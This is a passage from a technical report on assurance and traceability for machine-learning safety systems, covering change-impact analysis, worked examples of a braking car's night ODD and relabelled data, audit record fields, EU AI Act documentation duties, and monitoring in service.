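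These figures show that the tool takes few resources to run, but not that it improves an AI system or an audit. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their own tool with defects they chose themselves. They plan a study with outside teams to measure the effort needed to write requirements, the defects found and the time needed to prepare an audit.

An older public report, vnvspec's *Assessment Summary* (2026), shows how the cautious roll-up works. On 17 April it gave version 0.3.0 an overall verdict of "inconclusive", with 11 of 33 requirements lacking a clear pass. Four of the 11 had no evidence, including the requirement that tests cover at least 95% of the code. The report's headline count of seven inconclusive items leaves out these four, although a separate line gives coverage as 29 of the 33 requirements.

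### Finding what a change affects

Even when tests are easy to run, a team still needs to know which claims a change has undermined. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this, with the example of a driverless factory cart that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. Each piece of evidence in a GSN argument has tags, such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance", and is expressed as a metric or a logical formula. When the cart moves to another factory, an engineer searches the tags, and the tool recalculates the formulas and highlights evidence that is no longer valid.

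One formula supports the claim that a false alarm is a nuisance and not a danger. If every vehicle behind the cart keeps at least its own braking distance, an unnecessary stop cannot cause a collision from behind. Suppose the vehicles follow at 3 metres and need 2 metres to stop. The claim loses its support in a factory where heavier vehicles follow at the same distance but need 4 metres. Checking the published formula, which Cheng and colleagues simplified substantially, would not catch this, because an if-then formula remains true when its condition is false. The tool must also check that the vehicles keep their braking distance.

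The search has three possible outcomes. If all the evidence remains valid, the engineer updates the stored figures. If some of it fails, the team can try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits, people have to rewrite it, as when a team replaces an object detector with a model that labels every pixel. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but did not measure how much affected evidence the searches miss. The searches would miss evidence without the right tag, just as images without a weather tag dropped out of the runway sign team's matrix. Methods that follow existing links instead of tags can flag too much, and *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one that depends on people to remove the false positives.

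VNVSPEC's graph would need additions for this purpose. The overview in vnvspec's documentation lists object types for requirements, contracts, ODDs, hazards and evidence, but none for dataset versions or trained models. A team could record both as details of a test result, but it would then be hard to find everything that depends on one dataset.

### Adding night to the ODD

Suppose the team behind the hypothetical braking car has repaired its detector and won approval for daylight and dusk, with ODD 1, dataset 3 and model 7. The company now wants the braking system to work at night.

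| Record | Effect of adding night | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| ODD 1 | ODD 2 replaces it, with street lighting and the expected share of pedestrians in the dark | Systems engineer |
| Hazard analysis | Lacks night hazards, such as glare from oncoming headlights | Safety engineer |
| Stopping distance of 21 metres | Still valid if the system reacts as fast in the dark | Systems engineer confirms it |
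| Dusk recall of at least 95% | Still valid for dusk, but night needs its own limit | Systems and machine-learning engineers |
| Data requirements | Do not mention night | Machine-learning engineer writes new ones, safety engineer reviews them |
| Dataset 3 | Meets the old data requirements but not the new ones | Data team collects and labels dataset 4 |
| Model 7 | Approved only for ODD 1 | Machine-learning engineer trains model 8 |
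| Test results for model 7 | Do not apply to model 8 in any light | Independent testers repeat the day and dusk tests and add night tests |
| Vehicle tests | Include no night runs and no runs with model 8 | System test team |
| Claim that braking is acceptably safe | Open for ODD 2 until the team has closed every row above | Safety engineer revises it, assessor approves it |

The change starts with night driving, but the claims about daylight also need rechecking because retraining changes the weights the car uses during the day. Waymo's problems with school buses likewise began with a general software update.

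Every test passes and the graph shows no problem until somebody writes a night requirement. VNVSPEC would mark a night requirement without a test as inconclusive, but it cannot detect that the requirement is missing. The team therefore needs a rule that any edit to the ODD marks everything linked to it for review.

Less visible changes need the same treatment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, lists sensor recalibration, firmware updates and new users among the changes that can cause a claim to stop holding without an obvious failure. It recommends targeted tests for minor changes and re-evaluation of the system when hazards or core behaviour change, but not complete recertification after every observation.

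### Relabelling the data

Correcting the labels in a car's dataset can make claims about the car fail, even though nothing in the car changes. Suppose annotators had labelled people pushing bicycles as cyclists, and a new rule counts them as pedestrians. Model 7 had found 384 of the 400 pedestrians in the dusk test set, a recall of 96%. Relabelling adds 20 pedestrians, and the model had drawn a pedestrian box around only six of them. Recall falls to 390 out of 420, or 93%, below the 95% limit.

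| Record | Effect of the new labels | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| ODD and stopping distance | None | Nobody |
| Data requirement that defines "pedestrian" | Must include the new rule | Systems and machine-learning engineers agree on the wording |
| Dataset 3 | Version 3.1 replaces it for new work, but the team keeps version 3 because model 7 learned from it | Data team |
| Model 7 | Has the same weights, which reflect the old rule | Machine-learning engineer decides whether to retrain it |
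| Test results for model 7 | Out of date | Testers score the saved outputs again, without new driving |
| Claim about dusk | Fails | Safety engineer decides whether cars in service may keep using the function at dusk |
| Other models trained on dataset 3 | Raise the same questions | The owner of each model |

The last row is the easiest to miss. A smaller model trained to imitate model 7 inherits its definition of a pedestrian, and so does a labelling tool trained on dataset 3. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that a model's origins are harder to trace than an ordinary program's because a model can have several parents, such as a teacher model and a dataset. Current tracking tools record only some of these links.

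### What an auditor needs at each link

An auditor who opens one link should be able to judge it without relying on the team's memory. For the link between the night recall requirement and its test, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Stable identifier | Requirement NIGHT-01 and test NIGHT-T4, which the team never reuses for anything else |
| Version | ODD 2, dataset 4, model 8 |
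| Rule for sufficiency | At most 38 misses in 1,000 independent encounters, which shows with 95% confidence that recall is above 95% |
| Reviewer | The name and role of the person who accepted the rule and the result, with dates and reasons |
| Result | 31 misses, a pass, with a link to the full log |

The date of the rule matters because a team that sets the rule after seeing the result can choose one the model passes. SMIRK's test report, for example, used a looser limit than the written requirement and did not explain why. A dated rule with a named reviewer would have shown whether anyone had approved the change. The fields that Arief and colleagues list for requirements and evidence cover most of these items, but not the reviewer.

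Other proposals provide some of the missing parts. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) records which evidence supports a claim, which version of an AI model drafted a part of the argument, and who approved or changed it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses treating governance records as evidence, including records of waived risks and conditions on a system's use. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the standard fields for describing models and datasets include an identifier, a version, a metric and its decision threshold, but the threshold field doesn't include the reason for the number.

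*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) applies the same kind of chain to credit decisions. In its example, one group's approval rate is 0.65 times another's, but the policy requires at least 0.80. An auditor can trace this failure up to the planned remedy (reweighting the data), the risk of gender discrimination, the objective of fair credit decisions and the policy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

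The EU's AI Act lists much of the content of such a record but does not prescribe the links. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and test datasets for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers' data management must cover where the data came from, how they were labelled, what they are assumed to represent, and any gaps that prevent compliance. The data must also reflect the place and setting of use.

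Article 10 lets a combination of datasets meet the quality criteria. SMIRK's three datasets, which covered every required type of pedestrian only when combined, might therefore pass on that point. The summary above the legal text on the Commission's page omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound absolute.

Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 11* page states that a provider must draw this up before the system reaches the market and keep it up to date. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. The closest matches to the auditor's five items, from the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, are these:

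| Item | Closest provision in Annex IV |
|---|---|
| Stable identifier | None for individual requirements, datasets or tests |
| Version | The system's version and its relation to earlier ones, and relevant changes over its life |
| Rule for sufficiency | A description of why the performance metrics are appropriate |
| Reviewer | Test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons |
| Result | Test logs, and accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used |

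A provider could therefore submit a datasheet, a set of requirements and a signed test report without showing which data or test supports which requirement. VNVSPEC can fill in a skeleton of the Annex IV documentation from its graph, but the Act does not require a graph.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. For stand-alone uses such as employment and credit assessment, the original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Most systems in use before the new dates come under the Act only if their designs change significantly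 afterwards, so a team may need its change records to show whether the Act applies.

The Act applies to cars and aircraft indirectly, because EU bodies must take its requirements into account when they write rules for each industry. The Omnibus extends this duty in aviation law and moves machinery, which would normally include factory carts, to the same route. Makers of the braking systems discussed here therefore have to watch their own industry's rules for requirements similar to those in Article 10 or Annex IV.

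### When a complete graph is wrong

Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their quality gate checks how requirements are worded, not whether they are correct, so a precise requirement can still be the wrong one. Their diagnosis example seems to contain such a requirement. It requires the service to reject images with a blur score above 0.35 and defines the score as the variance of the Laplacian, a standard measure of how many sharp edges an image has. Sharp images score higher than blurred ones on this measure, so a service that followed the requirement literally would reject good images.

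Running the test would expose that mistake, because the service must reject every blurred image to pass. However, a service that rejects all images would also pass. The test also checks only blur, although an image can fall outside the ODD in other ways, such as being too dark. The graph still marks the user's requirement as covered through the single requirement about blur.

Links can also be wrong. To save work, VNVSPEC can create them by searching the code, including comments, for requirement identifiers. If a comment names a requirement to explain that a test does not check it, VNVSPEC could therefore link the two as if the test did.

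The roll-up accounts for missing evidence but not for weak evidence. A pass based on 14 snow images counts the same as one based on 14,000 unless the acceptance criterion sets a minimum sample size. Confidence in all the claims together can also be much lower than confidence in any one of them. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of 36 independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is $0.95^{36}$, or about 16%.

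A partial remedy is to store the doubts with the evidence. The templates of Bloomfield and colleagues include "argument defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and a separate argument about how much confidence each piece of evidence deserves. For the dusk claim, a defeater might be that the test images all come from one city. The safety engineer would have to answer it or leave the claim open. VNVSPEC's matrix distinguishes a sampled test from a formal proof, but it includes the number and independence of the samples only if the team records them.

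### Behaviour that does not stay fixed

A more basic objection is that the system may have changed since the record was made. In *Shifting Paradigms in Verification and Validation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Shadab, Kulkarni and Salado (2021) argue that current approaches assume a system's behaviour stays the same throughout its life. Systems that learn change their own behaviour, so in their view existing verification and validation methods are not fit for purpose, and engineers need new theory as well as better procedures.

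The objection is strongest for systems that keep learning in service. Aviation's draft standard avoids it by covering only models that stop learning before release. A test result for a frozen model stays valid for that model, although the model's failure rate still depends on the conditions of use and each retraining creates a new model. Change-impact analysis treats an evolving product as a series of fixed versions, each with its own evidence. This works well for a model updated twice a year, but not for one that adjusts its weights every hour, because nobody could review the versions in time.

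A second reply is to let evidence gathered in service change the argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for continuous assurance cases, in which such evidence can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim, but leaves the rules for updating claims to future work. Cody (2025) proposes test tools that base their evaluations on the state of the model, the surrounding system and the environment. Annex IV already requires a description of any changes the provider has planned in advance, as well as a plan for monitoring the system after release.

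Old evidence may remain useful when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies an autonomous vehicle that stays the same while its surroundings change, for example from autumn and winter to spring and summer. It combines evidence from earlier driving with new evidence, which reduces the new driving needed. The method assumes that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old ones. That may be plausible for a move from winter to summer but not from daylight to night, so the braking team could not reuse its daytime record this way.

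The team could instead collect night evidence by running the function silently, much as a fleet could test the aircraft braking aid. Herd and colleagues call this shadow mode. If a driver brakes hard when the detector has reported no pedestrian, the recording shows a probable miss.

Once the function is in service, the team needs a rule for when to reopen the claim. Suppose a fleet meets 200 pedestrians a day at dusk and can check each detection against another source. With a recall of 96%, the detector would miss an average of eight pedestrians a day. If the team investigates whenever there are 15 or more misses in a day, and misses are independent, a false alarm will occur about once every 60 days. If recall fell to 92%, the rule would trigger on nearly two days out of three. At night on quiet roads, with perhaps five pedestrians a day, collecting the same 200 encounters would take 40 days.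 Chen and colleagues list monitoring with incomplete information as an open research problem for digital twins. The same problem applies to the braking car, because the count leaves out any pedestrian whom both the detector and the other source miss.
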